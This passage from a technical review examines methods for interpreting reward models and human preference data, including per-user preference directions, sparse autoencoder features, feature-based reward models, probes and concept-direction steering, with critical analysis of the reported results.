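On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues compared the accuracy of each user's own direction with that of another user's direction, chosen at random. The average difference was about zero, as it was on Community Alignment.

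### Planting preferences to test the method

A method that finds no individual preferences may be unable to detect them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users who liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. All the users judged answers from the same pool of 1,200, and they disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction for everyone predicted 52% of the choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

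The method could therefore find individual preferences when they were strong and linear by design, but it was worse at identifying whose preferences they were. In a related test, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's learned direction was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's. For about half of the users, it was closer to someone else's. A description of an individual based on per-user terms could easily be wrong, even where those terms greatly improve predictions.

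The invented users differed from PRISM's participants in many ways, so Eldagla and colleagues ran a second control in which they planted a preference in PRISM itself. They chose a direction, removed the existing preference along it from the embeddings, and added an artificial one, so that half of the users liked one end of the direction and half liked the other. With 15 comparisons per user, the method's accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM's small number of comparisons per user therefore didn't prevent the method from finding this preference.

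But the planted preference was very strong. The weaker of the two strengths tested was half the length of a typical arrow between two answers. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a typical arrow extends only about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, so the planted difference was about 32 times as large as the ordinary variation. The planted preference also divided users into two opposite camps. Real differences in taste are probably weaker and more varied, and the experiment doesn't show that the method could find them with so little data.

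### Why individual preferences might be missed

Eldagla and colleagues note that their results concern what the method could recover and don't show that people lack individual preferences. The simplest explanation for the PRISM result is a lack of data. In the planted-preference test, each user had only 15 comparisons, and differences in accuracy and relevance could easily hide a person's mild preference for formal answers. This explanation works less well for Community Alignment, where users had far more comparisons and those with the most data gained nothing. But the shared directions there came from only 200 people, so they might not include a taste that only two or three of those people held.

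The embeddings could also be the problem. All of them came from one version of Skywork, which was trained to give an answer the same score whoever is asking. Such training does little to preserve information that matters only to some users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that users' profiles contain useful information about their preferences, but that giving a profile to a reward model helped with only some underlying language models. Repeating the test of Eldagla and colleagues with several language models would show whether their result is specific to Skywork.

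Their method also assumes that each person's preferences form a single direction. Someone may want jokes in small talk but not in medical advice. A single direction can represent this only if the embedding already distinguishes between jokes in the two settings. A more flexible model could learn the distinction from users' choices, though it would need more data from each user.

The users may also have been too similar. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes the evidence for personalised models as mixed and proves a condition under which models with shared features can learn efficiently. Suppose a model's features for some answer are wrong by a vector g. This changes the score for a user with weights λ by λ·g, so the user's choices can reveal the error only if λ·g isn't zero. For example, if everyone weighted brevity and formality equally, nobody's choices would reveal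 an error that overstated one and understated the other by the same amount. Kang's condition is that the users' weights vary enough to reveal every error that could change which answer is best.

If the condition holds, a simple learning method's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded, however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss grows at least logarithmically over time for every method in a broad class. The proof assumes linear user weights and a clear best answer for each prompt, so it doesn't cover every kind of preference. The result suggests that adding more users with similar tastes may not help.

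With these datasets and this reward model, a fitted per-user term is not good evidence for statements such as "this user cares more about safety than most people do." The population direction is a better candidate for interpretation because it does improve predictions.

### How the population direction differs from the reward head

Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction with Skywork's original reward head and found that the two are almost at right angles, although both represent preferences shared by many people.

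| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of the original head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy of the population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |

These accuracies come from a separate fit on a single division of the data, so they differ somewhat from the earlier ones.

Two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still produce similar scores if embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated numbers, and the first has 20 times the standard deviation of the second. The heads (1, 0) and (0.05, 1) have a cosine of only 0.05. But because the first number varies so much, it contributes half of the variance in the second head's scores, and the two heads' scores have a correlation of 0.71.

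Something similar seems to happen on Community Alignment. Removing the population direction's component along the original head shortens the direction by only 0.15%, but lowers the correlation between its scores and the head's from 0.75 to 0.08 and the accuracy from 70.5% to 66.3%. The population direction therefore captures some of what the original head measures, along with something else useful. On PRISM, the same change has little effect: the correlation falls only to 0.55 and the accuracy to 62.9%.

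Answer length, the most obvious explanation, probably doesn't account for the additional information on Community Alignment. Word count predicted only 50.8% of the choices.

The direction's angle is also a poor guide to its meaning because the angle depends on which users are in the sample. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, although their scores had a correlation of 0.92. The direction from one half correctly predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Two analysts who named these directions by their angles to concepts could therefore reach different conclusions about models that behave almost identically. Comparing the scores that the directions give to real answers would be more reliable.

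A name for the population direction might also apply to only one dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment, fewer than Skywork's original head did, so fitting it to PRISM's participants helped little in predicting other people's choices.

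## Sparse features that can be described in words

A population direction combines many preferences, so a single name is unlikely to fit it. Researchers can instead divide answers into smaller qualities, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request", and test which ones people prefer. They can look for these qualities without listing them in advance by using sparse autoencoders, which also produced the named features of recommenders.

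### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of features, each with its own direction in the embedding space, and rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few of them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a common version with two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the embedding and b is a list of constants learned in training. The encoder, W_enc, calculates a strength for every feature. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The decoder, W_dec, multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximate copy of the embedding. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many texts.

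Suppose an embedding is (1.2, 1.7), b is zero, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product with each direction, the strengths are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. With K = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.25, 1.66). The squared error is only 0.004. As is usual in practice, the dictionary has more features than the embedding has numbers.

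Limiting the number of active features can determine the directions of the axes. Suppose each of four answers contains either jokes or warnings but not both, and their embeddings are (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces all four embeddings exactly with one active feature each. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, the first embedding needs both features for an exact reconstruction. With only one allowed, its best reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 4.5. If two features could be active (K = 2), both dictionaries would reproduce all four embeddings exactly, so the rotation would again make no difference.

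Sparsity helps separate qualities only if they often occur separately. If every joke in the data came with an emoji, one feature for both would use up less of the sparsity limit than two, so the limit would not push the autoencoder to separate them. Varimax has a similar weakness because it relies on the factors being independent.

### Do the features come back?

Researchers need data with known features to test whether sparse autoencoders recover the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial embeddings, each 100 numbers long, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for roughly two thirds of the variance in the embeddings.

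Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, with rare features making up most of those missed. A dictionary that reproduces the embeddings well could therefore still miss a quality that appears in few answers, such as encouragement of self-harm.

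Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). TopK autoencoders were less consistent across runs than an older design, even though they did best on the artificial data. Their advantage there may depend on assumptions that real embeddings don't satisfy.

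In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small, old language model, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other runs, but many features returned nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, possibly because the model and dictionary were smaller.

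The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable features, then four times as many unstable ones because those are rarely active. Removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Of the descriptions of unstable features, 39% mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, compared with 11% for stable features.

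The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the embedding space each time. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. Within that part of the space, several sets of features describe the data about equally well, and the random start determines which set the autoencoder finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

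A convincing description isn't good evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When the researchers used features to edit specific facts in the model, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

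One of the random baselines was partly learned, because each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 can have a learned part of length 0.6, which is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The results still show that a good score on these tests isn't enough to establish that training found the model's own features, so a study that names features should also report the results of the same naming procedure on simpler directions.

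### Describing the choices in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to describe seven datasets of comparisons between answers. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Like Luo and colleagues, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's for each remaining pair, but they took the embeddings from a general OpenAI text model rather than from a reward model.

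They trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, with 32 features, of which an average of four are active per pair. A feature's strength can be negative, unlike in the TopK version above. For a "uses emojis" feature, a positive strength means that answer A uses more emojis, and a negative strength means that answer B does.

Larger dictionaries contained more redundant features and didn't predict choices any better. But on Community Alignment, a dictionary of 32 features yielded 24 distinct qualities that could be described reliably, and one of 128 features yielded 72. The number of qualities therefore depends partly on dictionary size, and 32 is not an estimate of how many concerns people have.

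The autoencoder receives the answers but not people's choices, so its features capture how the answers in a pair differ, which Movva and colleagues call *measurable* preferences. If no pair differs in its use of emojis, we can't tell from the data whether people like them. *Expressed* preferences are the differences that predict which answer people choose.

This distinction helps explain why PRISM and Community Alignment can seem to measure different values, although both asked participants to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, which differed in style, tone and how readily they discussed subjects such as abortion. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, so the answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment. Participants might have had the same preferences in both datasets,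 but they were choosing between answers that differed in different ways.

### Testing the descriptions

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature had a high value and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then judged which answer in each of 300 new pairs better fitted each description, or whether neither did. The correlation between these judgments and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. Movva and colleagues kept the description with the highest fidelity and discarded the feature if that correlation wasn't statistically significant.

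This is close to a proper prediction test, because GPT-5 wrote the descriptions without seeing the 300 pairs. But the reported fidelity is probably a little too high, because Movva and colleagues also used these pairs to choose the best of the five candidate descriptions. On average, 19.6 of the 32 sparse features still had a significant description, compared with 12.7 of the 32 embedding coordinates that varied most and 4.9 of the first 32 principal components, two simpler alternatives put through the same procedure. This suggests that many of the components Luo and colleagues used as reward heads would also be hard to describe.

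A description can pass the test and still be incomplete. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average for the sparse features was 0.33, which means that descriptions and features share only about 11% of their variation. The overlap is this small partly because GPT-5 mini could give only three judgments, while the features vary continuously. Movva and colleagues advise treating a description as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values.

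### From features to preferences

To find the expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a regression for each feature:

probability of choosing answer A = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The feature's value is z, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. If people like long answers and long answers tend to have headings, a regression without ℓ would attribute some of the effect of length to headings. The coefficient β measures what the feature adds for a given difference in length. It can still include the effect of any other quality that accompanies the feature, so Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features cause people's choices.

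The paper also converts β into a change in win rate, the predicted difference in how often an answer wins when it has more of the quality rather than less. The table shows some examples. LMArena is a website where users compare chatbots, HH-RLHF is a dataset of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments.

| Dataset | Quality | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
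|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualifications | +8% | 12% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% | 10% |
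| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |

The features in different datasets come from different dictionaries, so features with similar names may not measure the same thing. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general qualities and had GPT-5 mini mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several preferences still reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was strongly preferred on LMArena, but on PRISM it reduced an answer's chances of winning more than any other quality.

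We can't tell from an axis's name whether people favour the quality it describes. Developers often train reward models on a mixture of preference datasets, so opposite preferences can cancel out.

The result for sustainability shows how an accurate name can still mislead. Participants probably rejected these answers because the advice was irrelevant, not because they didn't care about the environment. Most of them (75%) placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that many mentioned sustainability where nobody had asked about it. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit and received advice about renting clothes to reduce waste. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

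### How much the features account for

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model that they trained on the same choices. They measured how well each predicted the choices by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which A won gets a higher prediction for A than a randomly chosen pair in which B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the sparse features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's.

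| Dataset | Sparse features | Full text embeddings | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The average of 67% is high for so few features, but results vary widely between datasets. The features capture nearly everything the reward model uses on LMArena but miss most of it on HH-RLHF. The full embeddings also miss about half on HH-RLHF, so adding more features to the dictionary could recover only part of what the current features miss. The embeddings cover only the answers, and some of the missing information may concern how well an answer fits the question. When Movva and colleagues added information about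 how question and answer relate, the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

They also compared the features with reasons that participants in Community Alignment had written for their choices. A language model judged whether any of the four active features matched the stated reason. It found a match for 60.4% of 5,000 choices, and for 33.3% when given four inactive features instead. One participant, for example, praised a list format for making a cycling route easier to follow, which matched a feature for itemised lists.

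The comparison with inactive features shows that a third of reasons match a feature by chance. The remaining 27 points are good evidence that the features describe differences people notice. They are weaker evidence that the features describe why people chose an answer. Active features are by definition ways the two answers differ, and people explaining a choice will usually mention such a difference. People are also often wrong about their own reasons.

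Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices in five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 descriptions were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters didn't check whether the descriptions fitted the features, so the fidelity test is better evidence of how well they fit.

*Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method, uses a language model to read pairs of responses and propose principles that explain the choices between them. Movva and colleagues compared ten qualities per dataset from each method. Of their own 50 qualities, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the earlier method. The earlier method's principles were more general and missed, for instance, that LMArena users favoured unsafe answers.

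There is less evidence that the features are stable across training runs. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random starts and matched each feature to the one in the other autoencoder with the most similar description. They report that most features had a close counterpart, and they print five matches as examples. One convincing match links "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" to a feature for refusing harmful, offensive or policy-violating content. Another links a feature for questioning the user's motives to one for asking questions or expressing confusion, though these could easily be active for different answers. Comparing the features' values on the same pairs of answers would be a stricter test.

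### Weights for individual people

The same features can also describe how people differ. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment participant a separate coefficient β for each feature and estimated how widely the coefficients varied. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Its average coefficient was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between people was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of participants preferred paragraphs.

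They then tested whether this difference helps predict choices. They fitted a general model to the participants who had made the fewest comparisons. For each of the others, they adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and tested the adjusted model on the rest. With 16 conversations, the AUC rose by 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain.

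Eldagla and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from per-user reward directions in the same dataset.

| | Movva and colleagues | Eldagla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between people | The weight on one named feature | Weights on 1 to 20 unnamed directions |
| Source of the embeddings | A general text model | A reward model, Skywork |
| People tested | Those with the most comparisons | 200 people, typically with 225 comparisons each |
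| Measure | AUC | Share of choices predicted correctly |
| Gain from individual weights | 1.1% | None detected |

Both results can be right. It takes much less data to estimate one number for a quality people are known to disagree about than to estimate several numbers for directions that might not represent that quality at all. Skywork's embeddings may also preserve less information about formatting than general text embeddings do. The measures also differ in what they can detect. If a personal weight raises the predicted probability of the response a person chose from 60% to 70%, AUC can improve, but accuracy stays the same because the predicted winner hasn't changed.

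Movva and colleagues chose the formatting feature because people in this dataset disagreed about it, so their estimate of the gain may be slightly too high. But the feature led the others by a wide margin, and estimates from separate halves of the participants agreed well on which qualities were divisive. Given enough comparisons, their result supports statements such as "this person prefers paragraphs", but not a fuller description of someone's values, and they note that the data are too sparse to estimate many coefficients per person. Fitting both methods to the same people and scoring them with the same measure would show how much of the disagreement remains.

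### Reward models built from features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* describes the data used to train reward models, but a reward model may respond to other things. Zhang and colleagues instead put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model itself. They call the result SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on the internal states of a language model at the ends of sentences. They then removed the second half of the language model, attached the encoder at that point, and trained the remaining layers and a reward head on people's comparisons. The score is a weighted sum of the features' strengths:

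r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

The version based on Llama 3 8B has M = 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active for any answer. Every score is therefore exactly the sum of at most 192 contributions, and if the features had reliable names, someone could use them to explain why an answer scored well.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to name each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature named "ethical considerations" has a positive weight and one named "derogatory and offensive" has a negative weight, as they should. But the printed examples fit the names only loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and change address often, which is suspicious but not offensive.

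To test whether a feature controls what its name suggests, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and changed its weight. In a second dataset, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while the scores of all other answers barely changed as a group. Under the scoring formula, a larger positive weight must raise the score of every answer for which the feature is active, so the result is informative mainly because it shows that the feature was active mostly for the intended answers. However, the comparison group combined bad answers to safety questions with answers on every other subject, so a rise in the scores of the bad answers could have gone unnoticed.

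SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while a comparable version of Skywork scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with random values of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The features the autoencoder learned therefore helped, although the reward model was still fairly good without them.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses existing autoencoders to pick the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 for which the opposite holds. It then takes the dot product of an answer's embedding with the direction of each of these 256 features and passes the results to a small neural network, which calculates the score. Because the network can combine these results in complicated ways, no single weight shows how a feature affects the score.

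| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| 256 random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole embedding | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within three points of the selected ones' accuracy on all three datasets, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are meaningful. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more robust than the whole embedding when the answers differ from those in training. Language models trained using the selected directions scored slightly higher than those trained using the whole embedding, for example 79.9% against 78.7% on safety. But this comparison didn't include random directions, which might have had the same advantage simply because they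 are also fewer than the embedding's dimensions.

### Experts that handle different prompts

Sparsity can also apply to whole reward heads. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models with several heads, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. The final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. With ordinary training, the router gives all experts nearly equal weight and the experts behave alike. Wang and colleagues added penalties that push the router to use only a few experts for each prompt, while still using each expert for at least some prompts. The penalties also push the experts' judgments to be uncorrelated.

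They tested this on Reddit comparisons about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without telling the model which topic was which. They named each of five experts after the most common topic among the prompts for which it received the most weight, then examined 50 new prompts per expert. With the penalties, 84.8% of these had the expected topic, versus 60.8% without them. For a question about crushing garlic before cooking, the router gave 88% of the weight to a cooking expert. The share of choices the model predicted correctly fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

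The names describe when an expert is used, not what it rewards. An expert named "Cooking" might favour short recipes, friendly advice or correct chemistry. On a larger dataset, the names again described requests, such as solving a competition mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues found that these names predicted the router's weights with an average fidelity of 0.38, compared with 0.21 for the method of Movva and colleagues and 0.09 for SARM. This suggests that SARM's names are unreliable, but the scores aren't quite comparable, because recognising the subject of a prompt is probably easier than recognising a subtle difference between answers.

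Wang and colleagues also tested whether the experts affect preferences as expected. They trained a model on comparisons that depended on a stated quality, such as clarity or creativity, and found the expert most associated with each quality. They then removed the stated quality from the prompts and gave that expert all the weight. This corrected more than 60% of the choices that the model got wrong without the expert. Randomly chosen experts corrected fewer choices, but still many, so part of the effect came from relying on a single distinctive expert, whether or not it matched the quality.

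The experts also helped the model adapt to new preferences. Wang and colleagues adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of choices based on a single quality, such as humour. Average accuracy across seven qualities rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for the same kind of model without the penalties. These gains are much larger than any found for individual people, but the task was also easier. Each set of examples followed one clear rule, and the starting accuracy was below 50%, which left a lot of room for improvement. On a dataset organised by user, the gain was 2.5 points.

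### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

A feature that separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones may track something much simpler than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 solutions that had received high rewards during a language model's training and 1,000 that had received low ones. Hoping to find features of good reasoning, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on another model's internal states as it processed these solutions.

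Nagilla and colleagues selected the features that best distinguished the two groups of solutions and measured how cleanly these features separated them, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). The selected features scored 0.79, and the whole dictionary scored 0.005. The high score is partly due to the selection, because the researchers measured separation on the same solutions they had used to choose the features.

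Nagilla and colleagues then checked for simpler differences between the groups. Among the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others, and the typical high-reward solution was more than twice as long. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section had a proper ending and whether there was a boxed answer achieved an average AUC of 0.70. A classifier based on the words achieved 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions. They conclude that their features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

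The evidence that the feature tracks completeness is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't track good reasoning. The AUC of 0.70 varied widely between splits of the data, and the word-based classifier did almost as well after the researchers removed the words that mark a final answer. The groups must also have differed in other ways, perhaps in the kinds of problem they contained. But a feature can't be taken as a sign of good reasoning if word counts separate the solutions about as well.

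One of the selected features was most active on words such as "think", "formula", "remember" and "must". Someone who saw only that list might well name it "careful reasoning". One could test the name by comparing correct and incorrect finished solutions of similar length to the same problems, and checking whether the feature was still more active for the correct ones.

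## Probes, concept directions and steering

Someone who names a feature after finding it can easily choose the wrong name, for example by calling it "good reasoning" when it actually tracks completeness. Researchers can also start with a named quality, such as politeness, collect texts that show it and texts that lack it, and look for a direction in the embedding space that separates the two groups. This gives them a named direction for almost any quality, including qualities that affect neither people's choices nor a model's scores.

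### Training a probe

To probe a reward model for harmlessness, a researcher computes the embeddings of answers that people have labelled harmless or harmful. The reward model stays fixed. Training adjusts only the probe's weights a and its constant b, until

σ(a·e + b)

is close to 1 for the harmless answers and close to 0 for the harmful ones. If the probe then labels new answers correctly, the embedding contains information about harmlessness.

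The reward model may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the reward head has weights (1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) might recognise harmless answers perfectly, but the head multiplies the second number by zero, so that number has no effect on the score.

A probe can also be trained to predict human preference. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe of a small language model picked the reply that people preferred in about 61% of 8,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF. As with a reward head, a linear probe's score for a pair is the difference between its scores for the two replies, whether it is trained on pairs or on single replies. The revised version of the paper therefore rejects an earlier version's argument that, because a probe trained on pairs did much better than one trained on single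 replies, the model represents preference mainly as a relation between two replies. On a related model, the two kinds of training gave 61.9% and 61.1%.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* applies probes to language models that have learned from feedback. The probes use the models' sparse features to estimate that feedback, and the paper compares the estimates with the true feedback. A mismatch could mean that the model learned the feedback incorrectly or that the probe missed part of what it learned.

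### Six qualities in reward models

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that probes reward models for six qualities. The harmlessness labels come from one public dataset, and the labels for the other five qualities come from another. Each probe is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers and tested on about 1,000 others. The easy version has two labels per quality, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version adds one in between.

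The table shows the share of correct labels for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the main results, and for a much weaker model.

| Quality | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, easy | RM-Gemma-2B, easy | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 54.5% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 74.5% | 51.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
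| Complexity | 91.1% | 90.9% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 82.2% | 63.0% |
| Average | 79.6% | 74.4% | 67.0% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, though none does well on every quality. The weaker model's scores are suspicious because it is barely above chance on harmlessness, yet matches or beats the best model on four other qualities. A third model, UltraRM-13B, has almost exactly the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, but in a different order, which may be a misprint.

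The most likely explanation is that both models' probes gave every answer the most common label. If 90.9% of the test answers have the same complexity label, a probe can score 90.9% without using the embedding. If this explanation is right, harmlessness is the only quality in the easy version on which the best model clearly beats guessing. One detail counts against this inference. Huo and colleagues put the split between the two helpfulness labels at about 42% to 58%, and the explanation requires the test answers to be less balanced than that. Selke and Balke avoided this problem with film genres by measuring how much a classifier improved on always giving the most common answer.

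Huo and colleagues also tested whether the probe scores predict how well a reward model trains a language model. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to train the same language model. For every quality, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the resulting language model's win rate on that quality. The benchmark could therefore help developers choose a reward model. The correlations don't show that the reward models used the probed qualities, because more training data could have improved the probe scores and the language models separately.

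Huo and colleagues tried to identify the qualities behind a particular score by computing a central point in the embedding space for each label and measuring how far a new answer lay from these points. An answer to "How to make a pipe bomb?" lay close to the points for harmlessness, so they concluded that its score relied on harmlessness. But the distance doesn't involve the reward head, so it can show only that the answer resembles others with harmlessness labels.

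The distances still helped to spot unreliable scores. When Huo and colleagues had training ignore answers far from every central point, the language model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen answers gave 54.3%.

### Concept directions and the reward head

A concept direction is simpler to compute than a probe. Suppose two polite texts have the embeddings (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two rude ones have (1, 1) and (3, 1). The polite average is (4, 2) and the rude average is (2, 1), so the difference is (2, 1). Dividing this difference by its length gives the politeness direction, about (0.89, 0.45).

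If the second number in these embeddings tracks length, then the polite texts were also longer, and the "politeness" direction partly tracks length too. A reward head of (0, 1) would then reward only length, but it would still have a cosine of 0.45 with the "politeness" direction.

Nadaf computed directions for six qualities in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and compared each with the reward head. ArmoRM combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so he used the average of its 19 directions. He also added multiples of each direction to the model's internal state, from −2 to 2 times its length, and measured how much the reward changed per unit.

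| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: change in reward | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

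Skywork's reward rose in a nearly perfect straight line, which Nadaf considers strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a direction. But the scoring formula alone would produce that line. If h is the final internal state and v is a direction of length 1, then

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v) = α × ‖w‖ × (cosine between w and v)

The change in reward per unit is then the cosine multiplied by the length of the reward head. The ratio of change to cosine is between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts on Skywork, as expected if Nadaf added the directions at the last layer, which is his software's default. The second Skywork column therefore mostly repeats the first, and any direction would pass this test, even one labeled with the wrong concept.

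Nadaf describes the effects on ArmoRM as about 1% of those on Skywork, but ArmoRM's rewards are also on a much smaller scale. The typical reward gap between two answers in the helpfulness pairs was 6.4 on Skywork and 0.08 on ArmoRM. One unit of "helpfulness" therefore changed the reward by 13% of a typical gap on Skywork and 10% on ArmoRM, which are much closer than the raw effects. The cosines don't depend on reward scale, so they are better evidence that these concepts line up less well with ArmoRM's average direction.

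The directions' names are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet the directions for both have positive cosines with both reward heads. Perhaps the texts written to show a quality also tended to be better or more elaborate than those written to lack it.

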